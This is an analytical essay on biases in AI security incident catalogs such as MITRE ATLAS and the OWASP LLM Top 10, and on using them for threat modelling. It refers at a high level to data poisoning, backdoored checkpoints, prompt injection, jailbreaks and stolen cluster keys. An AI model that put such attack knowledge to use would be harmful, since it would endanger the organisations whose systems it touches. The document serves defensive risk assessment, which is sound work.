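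One way to measure detection is to plant attacks and see how many the defenders find. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund red team exercises at leading AI companies. The attackers would start with full access to the system and knowledge of its defenses, then lose these advantages round by round. This would show how strong the defenses must be to detect and block an attack. However, the paper says it is unclear how to test for poisoning of pre-training data, which a model learns from first. A measured detection rate would be especially useful for this kind of attack.

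The six ATLAS Incidents that reached a training pipeline all happened on public services or exposed servers, where outsiders could look. If an intruder used a stolen password to copy a checkpoint from a private bucket, probably only the victim or its cloud provider could notice. None of the six involved a stolen password, but this is therefore weak evidence that intruders rarely use them.

### Disclosure

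A company that detects an attack may keep quiet for fear of losing customers or being sued. Musser and colleagues found that organizations rarely shared information about attacks, even with other companies in their supply chain. Participants from industry and government said regular exchanges would help them, but they had no trusted forum, and bureaucracy and company culture hindered sharing. Christina Liaghati of MITRE co-wrote the report, and MITRE opened its private incident-sharing channel the following year. With that channel, more victims may report attacks, though only privately.

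The law compels disclosure only in some cases. Musser and colleagues describe US cybersecurity law in 2023 as a patchwork, with requirements for health data, financial information and critical infrastructure but no clear statutory duties for most companies. If an intruder copied the leaf firm's photographs along with farmers' names, rules on personal data might require the firm to tell the farmers. If the intruder took only a checkpoint, or swapped some labels, the firm might not have to tell anyone. Disclosure can also create legal risk. Musser and colleagues suggest that US regulators could accuse a company of deception if foreseeable weaknesses contradicted its claims about a model's robustness, and a public account of a successful attack could become evidence.

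In six of the 18 ATLAS Incidents, the target or its supplier reported the attack. These reporters were Microsoft (twice), PyTorch, the identity-checking company ID.me, Amazon and Anthropic. PyTorch and Amazon had distributed malicious code and needed to warn their users. In one of its two cases, Microsoft was taking legal action against a group that had bypassed the safeguards on its AI service. All five supply technology to others. No hospital, bank or farming business appears as the reporter of an attack on a model it trained for its own use.

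Researchers who find a flaw also need a way to report it to the vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, and found no public reporting channel for 96 of them (36 percent). Reporting is hardest at the vendors most relevant to training pipelines. Among companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning, 68 percent lacked a channel, compared with 8 percent of companies that provide models.

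Piao and colleagues suggest that such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot. That may be true of many products, but hundreds of companies left their Ray clusters open to the internet. Researchers without a reporting channel can still publish a finding or go through a third party, so these percentages do not show how many flaws stay secret.

### Who supplies the case studies?

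The actor and reporter fields in the July 2026 release of ATLAS show where MITRE gets its material.

| Label | Source | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, by who carried it out | Security companies | 27 |
| | Individual researchers | 10 |
| | Academic or mixed teams | 6 |
| | Microsoft | 5 |
| | MITRE | 1 |
| | A news site | 1 |
| Incident, by who reported it | Security companies | 8 |
| | The target or its supplier | 6 |
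| | Others | 3 |
| | No reporter named (Clearview AI) | 1 |

Counting the Clearview AI leak, which the security company spiderSilk found, security companies account for 36 of the 68 case studies, or 53 percent. They have good reason to publish because research attracts customers, and their reports usually describe an attack step by step, which makes it easier to encode. A university that lost a dataset would not have that motive or be practiced at writing such reports.

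A few prolific people also influence which attacks enter the catalog. Five of the ten Exercises by individuals come from one blog, Embrace the Red, and all five concern chatbots or AI agents. If its author had focused on storage buckets instead, ATLAS might contain five more case studies on training pipelines.

Catalogs also differ in what they accept. Researchers at Lumia Security showed that someone with access to a computer's memory could take login tokens from the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary that would merit a CVE. MITRE still made the attack an ATLAS case study. ATLAS therefore includes some findings that vendors reject, whereas a vendor's judgment that a flaw is not a vulnerability can keep it out of the CVE list.

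### Novelty and new products

Editors of a knowledge base have little reason to keep recording attacks that use the same technique, since readers learn nothing new from them. MITRE notes that LLMjacking is "ongoing and evolving" but that its entry covers only Sysdig's first report. The second campaign against Ray clusters has no entry. Skynet, unfinished malware whose prompt injection failed in every test, has an entry that describes it as a new class of malware. Several of the sources that MITRE cites have "first" in their titles, including reports on the first known campaign against AI workloads and the first AI-powered malware. Favoring new attacks is a sensible way to collect techniques, but it makes common attacks look as rare as unusual ones.

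New kinds of product also attract attention. About 25 of the 35 case studies that MITRE added after September 2025 concern chatbots, assistants or agents, compared with about eight of the first 33. Part of the increase surely reflects a real rise in attacks, because companies now use far more agents, giving attackers more targets.

But the increase was also a goal. Cunningham and Dotter list wider coverage of agents and language models among the achievements of the Secure AI project. The project also wrote scenarios for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. According to MITRE ATLAS, the security company Zenity helped develop the agent techniques that appeared in September 2025. Zenity's researchers also carried out two of the Exercises, both against Microsoft's AI assistants and agents.

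### Ten months from attack to entry

MITRE gives usable dates for both the attack and the creation of the catalog entry in 58 case studies. The median delay between the two is 310 days. This figure excludes the PyTorch compromise, whose entry has an impossible creation date, and nine attacks dated only to the year. Two other entries have creation dates about four months too late, but correcting them would lower the median by only about a week.

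The delay includes the time an attack takes to pass all three filters. Attackers began exploiting Ray clusters in September 2023, Oligo Security published its findings about half a year later, and MITRE created its entry about a year after that. For most Exercises, the delay begins with the researchers' own report, so nearly all of it comes from curation.

MITRE can be much faster, as when it created four entries on OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent, within three to 12 days of the research they describe. Its move to monthly releases has not made it that fast in general. The 23 entries it created in 2026 have a median delay of 309 days, and publishing more often doesn't shorten the delay much if the editors are still working through old reports.

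The LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning compromises may be missing from ATLAS because MITRE has not reached them yet. At the end of July 2026, the LiteLLM attack was 129 days old and the PyTorch Lightning attack was 92 days old. Only nine of the 58 entries had appeared within 129 days. Because of these delays, anyone who uses ATLAS to compare this year's attacks with last year's will undercount this year's.

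### Money and headlines

Bounty platforms affect which attacks get recorded even before anyone finds a flaw, because researchers choose where to look partly by what pays. Huntr's rules offered up to $3,000 for a flaw in a model file format and usually nothing for a leaked key, even if the key opened a storage bucket of training data, so a researcher who needed the money would study file formats.

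A change in eligibility rules can also change the totals abruptly. The number of huntr reports on training software would rise after the platform narrowed its scope to AI in 2023 and fall to zero after it closed its open-source program in June 2026, even if the software stayed the same. Apache's refusal to accept huntr's reports would similarly affect the figures for its own projects.

Companies' own programs also steer researchers. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' policies accepted reports of data poisoning in six of seven mentions, model extraction in nine of ten, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, in only three of 11. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most comparable ordinary flaws, four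 paid less and 20 paid the same. This pattern mildly favors research on training data, but most vendors' policies do not mention AI flaws at all.

In catalogs based on news reports, journalists do much of the detecting. A reporter can see a chatbot's offensive answer and quote it, but has nothing to show readers when a dataset is poisoned. Piao and colleagues matched 320 events in the AI Incident Database to 47 AI vendors. Most of the events concerned harmful content, while vendors' policies and academic papers focused on technical weaknesses. Musser and colleagues had already observed that the database relies on public reporting and covers failures and misuse more than deliberate manipulation. The predominance of harmful content in the database therefore doesn't show that technical attacks are rare.

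### Were the early cases realistic?

Critics have also complained that catalogs include too much. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) re-examined attacks that others had called "real-world". They applied the term only to attacks that happened outside academia, against a victim who did not want the attack, by an attacker who meant harm.

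They started mainly from ATLAS. They dropped cases without a detailed reference and cases like Tay, in which people had done all the work by hand, then added some well-known examples from elsewhere. Of the eight cases they examined, five are in ATLAS:

| Case | Would an attacker have a reason to do it? | Suggested defense |
|---|---|---|
| Evading Cylance's malware detector | Yes, but criminal use might be unconfirmed | A more robust model |
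| Copying translation services | Hardly, since copying all the languages would take over 5,000 runs | None needed |
| Clearview AI leak | Yes, but criminal use might be unconfirmed | Keep the original data offline, watermark the copy in use, and limit what queries reveal |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Doubtful, since other parts of the filter still worked | None needed |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | Yes, it brought in $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |

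Only the tax fraud clearly meets their definition, and they thought ordinary identity checks could have prevented much of it. They concluded that most companies should not pay for robust models, which resist manipulated inputs but cost more to train and make more mistakes on normal inputs.

A simple calculation supports this conclusion. Let A be the normal model's accuracy and p the share of its inputs that come from attackers. Suppose attacks always fool the normal model and all errors are equally harmful. If we ignore the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With 95 percent accuracy and 1 percent of inputs from attackers, the robust model would have to be more than 94.05 percent accurate.

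The result depends heavily on p, which can't be determined from a catalog. If the company had noticed half of the attacks, the true p would be 2 percent, and the robust model would need to be only 93.1 percent accurate. Raff and colleagues sensibly recommend that companies check a random sample of predictions by hand, which lets them estimate an upper bound on p without relying on anyone to report an attack.

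Their treatment of poisoning is less convincing. They put its probability at about zero and rated it "unrealistic" or "impractical", depending on how much the attacker knows. They found no examples in which the attacker had partial or minimal knowledge of the model, and speculated that such attacks were too difficult. Poor detection would explain the lack of examples equally well. They also excluded Tay, and their rule on references would exclude VirusTotal, so neither of the two ATLAS Incidents involving poisoned data could count.

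They did propose a cheap defense against some poisoning. A company can cryptographically sign each piece of data together with its label, so any later change to either invalidates the signature. This would expose an intruder who swapped labels in the leaf firm's bucket, but not someone who posted doctored photographs before the firm collected them. A catalog would then be more likely to record the first kind of poisoning than the second, regardless of which was more common.

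Raff and colleagues wrote before most of the recorded attacks on chatbots and agents. They advised governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to take robustness seriously, and thought it realistic that a hacker could poison a supplier's model to reach its customers.

### Is ATLAS too late?

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, make the opposite criticism, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. A company that waits for a case study may be attacked before one is published. They rate ATLAS on seven dimensions and give it full marks only for AI security. It gets partial marks for supply chains and for coverage of a system's whole life cycle, and none for content safety, multiple types of media, unified integration, or multiple agents and their tools.

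The median delay of 310 days supports the general complaint, but the rating for agents and tools is too harsh. By the time the report appeared in December 2025, MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents' tools. ATLAS had also included Morris II, a demonstration of a worm that spreads between AI email assistants, since March of that year. Cisco also assigned the ratings itself, and it gave its own competing framework the top rating on all seven dimensions.

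*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five kinds of attack as missing from ATLAS. They include adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone changes a model's behavior by training it further, and Rowhammer, which changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Such gaps come from what contributors submit and what MITRE has time to add. They do not come from a rule that attacks must have real victims, since a technique needs only a research demonstration to qualify as Feasible.

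In reply to both criticisms, defenders of ATLAS can say that it records what attackers can do and isn't meant to measure how often they do it. Its maturity grades, for instance, rate evidence rather than frequency. That is enough for some purposes, such as designing red-team exercises. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends ATLAS for this because its content comes from real cases and demonstrations, so that "threats are emulated, not invented". A red team needs only one well-documented example of a poisoned dataset, however many the catalog contains.

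The reply is weaker when readers use the grades to set priorities, which Cunningham and Dotter say is the purpose of the maturity filter. A technique becomes Realized only after somebody has detected, disclosed and recorded a real attack that used it. If attackers edited the parameters of a hundred companies' models and nobody noticed, the technique would stay at Demonstrated.

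## How can a threat model use these records?

How far a threat model can rely on a catalog depends on what its authors want to infer from it.

### Four inferences

People use catalogs to infer that an attack is possible, that a whole sequence of steps works, that one attack is more common than another, or that an unrecorded attack is unlikely.

One well-documented record is enough to show that an attack is possible. It can be an Exercise or, if the team runs the affected version, a CVE record or a paid huntr report. ATLAS is a good source of such records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive of the catalogs it reviewed for threats to models and their supply chains, including altered checkpoints and backdoors planted through fine-tuning data.

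A record shows that an attack sequence works only if somebody carried out every step against a comparable system. A CVE record or bounty report usually covers one step. An ATLAS case study can cover them all, but readers have to separate the steps that happened from those that "could" have happened. All three steps in the PyTorch entry happened, so it supports a path from a false package to stolen keys. The Clearview AI entry supports only its first two steps, from an open account to private code.

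Comparing how often attacks occur requires knowing, besides the recorded count, how many systems were exposed to each attack and what share of attacks reached the catalog. Foundjem and colleagues tried to account for exposure by dividing the number of recorded attacks on each family of models by a measure of its use, based on downloads and citations. Small language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that needs little compute, rose from fifth place, with 37 attacks, to second. The adjustment is rough, and it doesn't correct for attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

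An empty record is the hardest to interpret. If the number of attacks follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each attack independently has a chance q of reaching the catalog, the chance that the catalog contains none is e^(−λq), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/q. An empty record would therefore be good evidence against an expected total much above 3 if every attack reached the catalog, but it would still be compatible with an expected total of 300 if only 1 percent did. The analyst needs to know the number of firms as well as q, because 300 attacks would be a serious danger to 1,000 firms but a small one to 100,000.

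*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem. It ranks the recorded techniques of 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that target healthcare, mainly by how many of the 44 used each technique, then extends the results to hospital AI systems through links between ATT&CK and ATLAS. No technique for reconnaissance (gathering information before an intrusion) reached either of the top two priority levels. Rahi and colleagues warn that a low ranking is no reason to neglect reconnaissance, because attackers' earliest moves leave the fewest traces.

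The researchers are less careful about techniques for gaining initial access, whose recorded share fell from 9 percent in 2017 to zero in 2024. They attribute this mainly to a change in attackers' behavior, although they concede that poorer evidence could also explain it. But every intrusion still requires a way in. Much of the fall probably comes from their method, which dates each technique by its earliest documented user, so techniques already known in 2017 would not count again in 2024.

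### A small team's threat model

Suppose four people at the leaf firm fine-tune an open image model from Hugging Face on their own data. They scrape photographs from the web and install the latest public packages. They keep their data and checkpoints in a cloud bucket and train on a Ray cluster they share with other groups in the firm.

One permanent key gives full access to the bucket, and there are copies of it on the cluster and all four laptops. The cluster accepts jobs from any machine on the firm's network. The base model is better protected because the team requests one exact version from a well-known publisher, in a file format that can't carry commands.

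The 14 ATLAS case studies in which an attack reached a pipeline can be grouped into five threats to this team. The table ranks the threats by number of case studies. It breaks ties by number of Incidents, then by what the attacker needs, the possible damage and whether the team would notice.

| Threat | Case studies (Incidents) | Rank by count | What the attacker needs | Possible damage | Would the team notice? | New rank |
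|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered base model | 4 (1) | 1 | A way to change the pinned model | Hidden backdoor | Probably not | 5 |
| Poisoned training data | 3 (2) | 2 | A web page the team scrapes | Wrong answers about some leaves | Probably not | 4 |
| Malicious package or other public code | 3 (1) | 3 (tie) | A release the team installs | Stolen bucket key | Probably, through public warnings | 3 |
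| Intruder in private storage | 3 (1) | 3 (tie) | One key | Theft or alteration of all data and checkpoints | Probably not | 1 |
| Hostile job on the cluster | 1 (1) | 5 | Any machine on the firm's network | Stolen bucket key, altered training run | Only if work slows down | 2 |

The bucket moves to first place because one stolen key exposes everything, and an intruder using it looks like a member of the team. The team should begin with keys that expire, read-only access for jobs that don't need to write, access logs, and saved copies of earlier files. A ranking by count would have put model scanning and data screening ahead of these measures.

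The cluster moves from last place to second. Only one case study covers this kind of attack, but it describes hundreds of compromised clusters. For this team, one infected laptop in another group would be enough to start an attack. The higher rank makes it urgent to turn on Ray's token authentication and limit which machines can reach the cluster.

Malicious packages still rank third. They can steal the same key, but thousands of other people install the same release, and one of them may report the attack, as a LiteLLM user did. The defense is still to pin package versions and wait a few days before installing new ones.

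Poisoned data drops from second to fourth. Its high rank came from two Incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, which have little in common with scraping leaf photographs. The attack would be easy to carry out and hard to notice, but it would do limited damage here. The team can put off buying a data-screening product and record each photograph's source and digital fingerprint, so that it can trace and remove bad ones later. A bank training a fraud detector should probably rank this threat much higher.

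The base model drops from first to last because the team already has the main defenses. The case studies involve lookalike names, reused addresses, files that run commands and an impostor's company account. The team can therefore delay adding a model scanner, but it must keep using the exact version and the safe file format. If someone switched to a pickle file from an unknown uploader, this threat would move close to the top.

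Two of the other threats also lead to the bucket key. Removing the permanent key from the cluster and the laptops would reduce the danger from packages, hostile jobs and direct intrusion all at once. A count of case studies would not show this. The new ranks are still judgments, and another analyst might swap the second and third, but the two analysts could discuss their disagreement by looking at the team's settings.

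Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, turn this kind of reasoning into fixed rules. An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 by inspecting evidence such as configuration files and build logs. The rules link these controls to the mitigations that ATLAS lists for each technique and produce a feasibility rating for the technique, also from 0 to 3. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a certain kind of access, for example through a supplier or as an insider, and they state that the result is not a probability or a forecast of incidents.

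Huang and colleagues tested their rules on five open-source AI projects by raising a selected set of controls to the top score. In KServe, which runs finished models, the number of techniques rated least feasible rose from two to nine. The worst rating stayed the same because other controls were still missing. They had designed the rules so that stronger controls could never raise a feasibility rating, so the test shows only that the tool responds to changes in controls, not that the projects would suffer fewer attacks.

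### The OWASP Top 10 and 7,714 records

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on large language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares an expert ranking for the 2026 list, based on votes from about 29 practitioners, with a large set of public records. Lambros and Wilson both belong to the OWASP group responsible for the list.

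The dataset contains 7,714 records, of which 6,639 received usable labels. Of those, 6,297 are security entries from CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV, and 342 are harm entries from AIAAIC. Three language models independently assigned each record to one of 20 risks or marked it as out of scope. A human reviewer then judged 1,200 records to measure the models' mistakes.

Measuring the accuracy of the labels mattered because it varied widely. The labels were correct 93 percent of the time for prompt injection, but only 13 percent of the time for weaknesses in vector databases, which let AI applications search text by meaning. Lambros and Wilson used these error rates in a statistical model to estimate how often each risk really occurred in the records. For example, if the labeling models gave 100 records a label, half of those labels were right, and the models found only a quarter of all true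 cases, the basic correction would give a count of 100 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 200. Lambros and Wilson also carried the uncertainty through to the final ranks, many of which could plausibly vary by ten places or more.

The corrected ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but 12th in the records, and misinformation ranked 13th among the experts but second in the records. Disclosure of sensitive information was near the top of both rankings.

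Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust". They tested whether a different classifier would change the ranking derived from the records, which gives little evidence about whether the experts were right. None of four other language-model classifiers beat the original one, whose ordering was close to the human reviewer's (a correlation of 0.918). The test was narrow even as a test of classifiers, because three of the four models had also helped label the original records and all four date from 2024 or 2025.

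A second collection gives further reason for caution, because the classification reproduced only 26 percent of the labels on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had selected. That is about 12 incidents if each had one label, which is probably better than guessing among 20 risks but is poor support for detailed rankings. The categories are difficult for people too. The reviewer overruled the models' consensus on 553 of the 1,200 records, and nobody independently checked the reviewer.

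The largest problem is that about 95 percent of the labeled entries come from vulnerability databases. Lambros and Wilson call these entries incidents, but most are records of flaws. Prompt injection may rank low because it is often hard to describe as a fixable flaw in one product. Lambros and Wilson suggest instead that defenses stop many attempts, leaving fewer successes to report, but a CVE record doesn't require a successful attack. The published records also lack their original database identifiers, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same flaw was counted more than once.

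The comparison adds even less for training pipelines. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many cases of data and model poisoning their 7,714 records missed, so they placed that risk in the middle group of their final ranking by expert vote alone.

### Automated threat assessment

Krawczyk and colleagues note that ATLAS lacks the structured format needed to track vulnerabilities automatically. Before software can use it, researchers must connect its techniques to other data. Foundjem and colleagues did this with AI agents that extracted attack techniques from research papers and linked them to CVE records, affected software and public discussions of flaws. A neural network then used these links to predict the severity of each flaw.

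They tested three parts of the system:

- **Sorting flaws by type of threat:** On 200 CVE records, a second check by GPT-4o raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.87 when averaged over the threat types.
- **Predicting severity:** The predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with official CVSS scores. However, the network had learned from a target built out of CVSS scores, so this is weak evidence that it can identify real danger.
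- **Helping analysts:** In a two-week trial with 16 security analysts and 412 incidents, the average time to first action fell from 37 minutes to 28. The trial showed that analysts acted faster, but not that they chose the right incidents first.

Foundjem and colleagues use frequency to decide which tactics and stages deserve attention, though the system's severity score is not simply a count of attacks. The most common tactic was preparing an attack on a model, which occurred 30 times in their 93 scenarios. But most of those scenarios came from research papers, so the ranking partly reflects what researchers like to study.

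*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) uses catalog frequency to measure risk much more directly. It sorts events from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups and sets each group's likelihood, from 0 to 5, by its rank in number of incidents. Training data poisoning, with 31 incidents, has a likelihood of 4, and supply chain attacks, with 15, have a likelihood of 2. Both have the maximum impact score of 5.

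The next step converts likelihood L and impact I, each divided by 5, into a severity of 1 − e^(−3LI). Poisoning gets 0.909 and supply chain attacks get 0.699. After the same adjustments for context and safeguards, the final scores are 0.756 and 0.682, which put poisoning in the "High" tier and supply chain attacks in "Moderate". The difference comes entirely from the number of incidents. A company that followed these tiers could give package security a lower priority because the database's rules exclude most package compromises.

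Muhammad and colleagues varied likelihood and impact by at most 10 percent and found that the scores were stable, as would be expected of almost any smooth formula. They acknowledge that the database suffers from underreporting, but their test would not reveal whether poisoning was ten times as likely as a supply chain attack to enter the database, or a tenth as likely. The incident counts also need checking, since the 29 groups add up to 624 incidents, about half of the more than 1,200 they report sorting.

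### When imperfect counts are still useful

A security team that ignores the counts must still decide where to spend its budget, and its judgment can still be biased. Experts may overrate a threat they have just read about or one that topped last year's list. Lambros and Wilson therefore combine the two sources, giving three-quarters of the weight to the experts' vote and one-quarter to the records. A large disagreement between the two can then move a risk up or down, but a flawed dataset can't overturn the experts' view. The weights are a matter of judgment, but stating them openly lets others try different ones.

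Counts are most useful when the difference between them is larger than any plausible difference in reporting. Suppose a catalog has 200 attacks of one kind and ten of another. If the first kind is at most five times as likely to reach the catalog, it is at least about four times as common, allowing for chance variation. If it could be 20 times as likely to reach the catalog, the two kinds may be equally common. An analyst who can't give exact reporting rates may still be able to defend an upper limit on their ratio.

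By this test, the leaf team learns almost nothing from its counts of four, three, three, three and one. Even without chance variation, a fourfold difference in reporting could explain the largest gap. A single record can be more useful than the totals. If the team ran an old MLflow server, for instance, the KEV entry would be a good reason to update it before fixing a similar flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.
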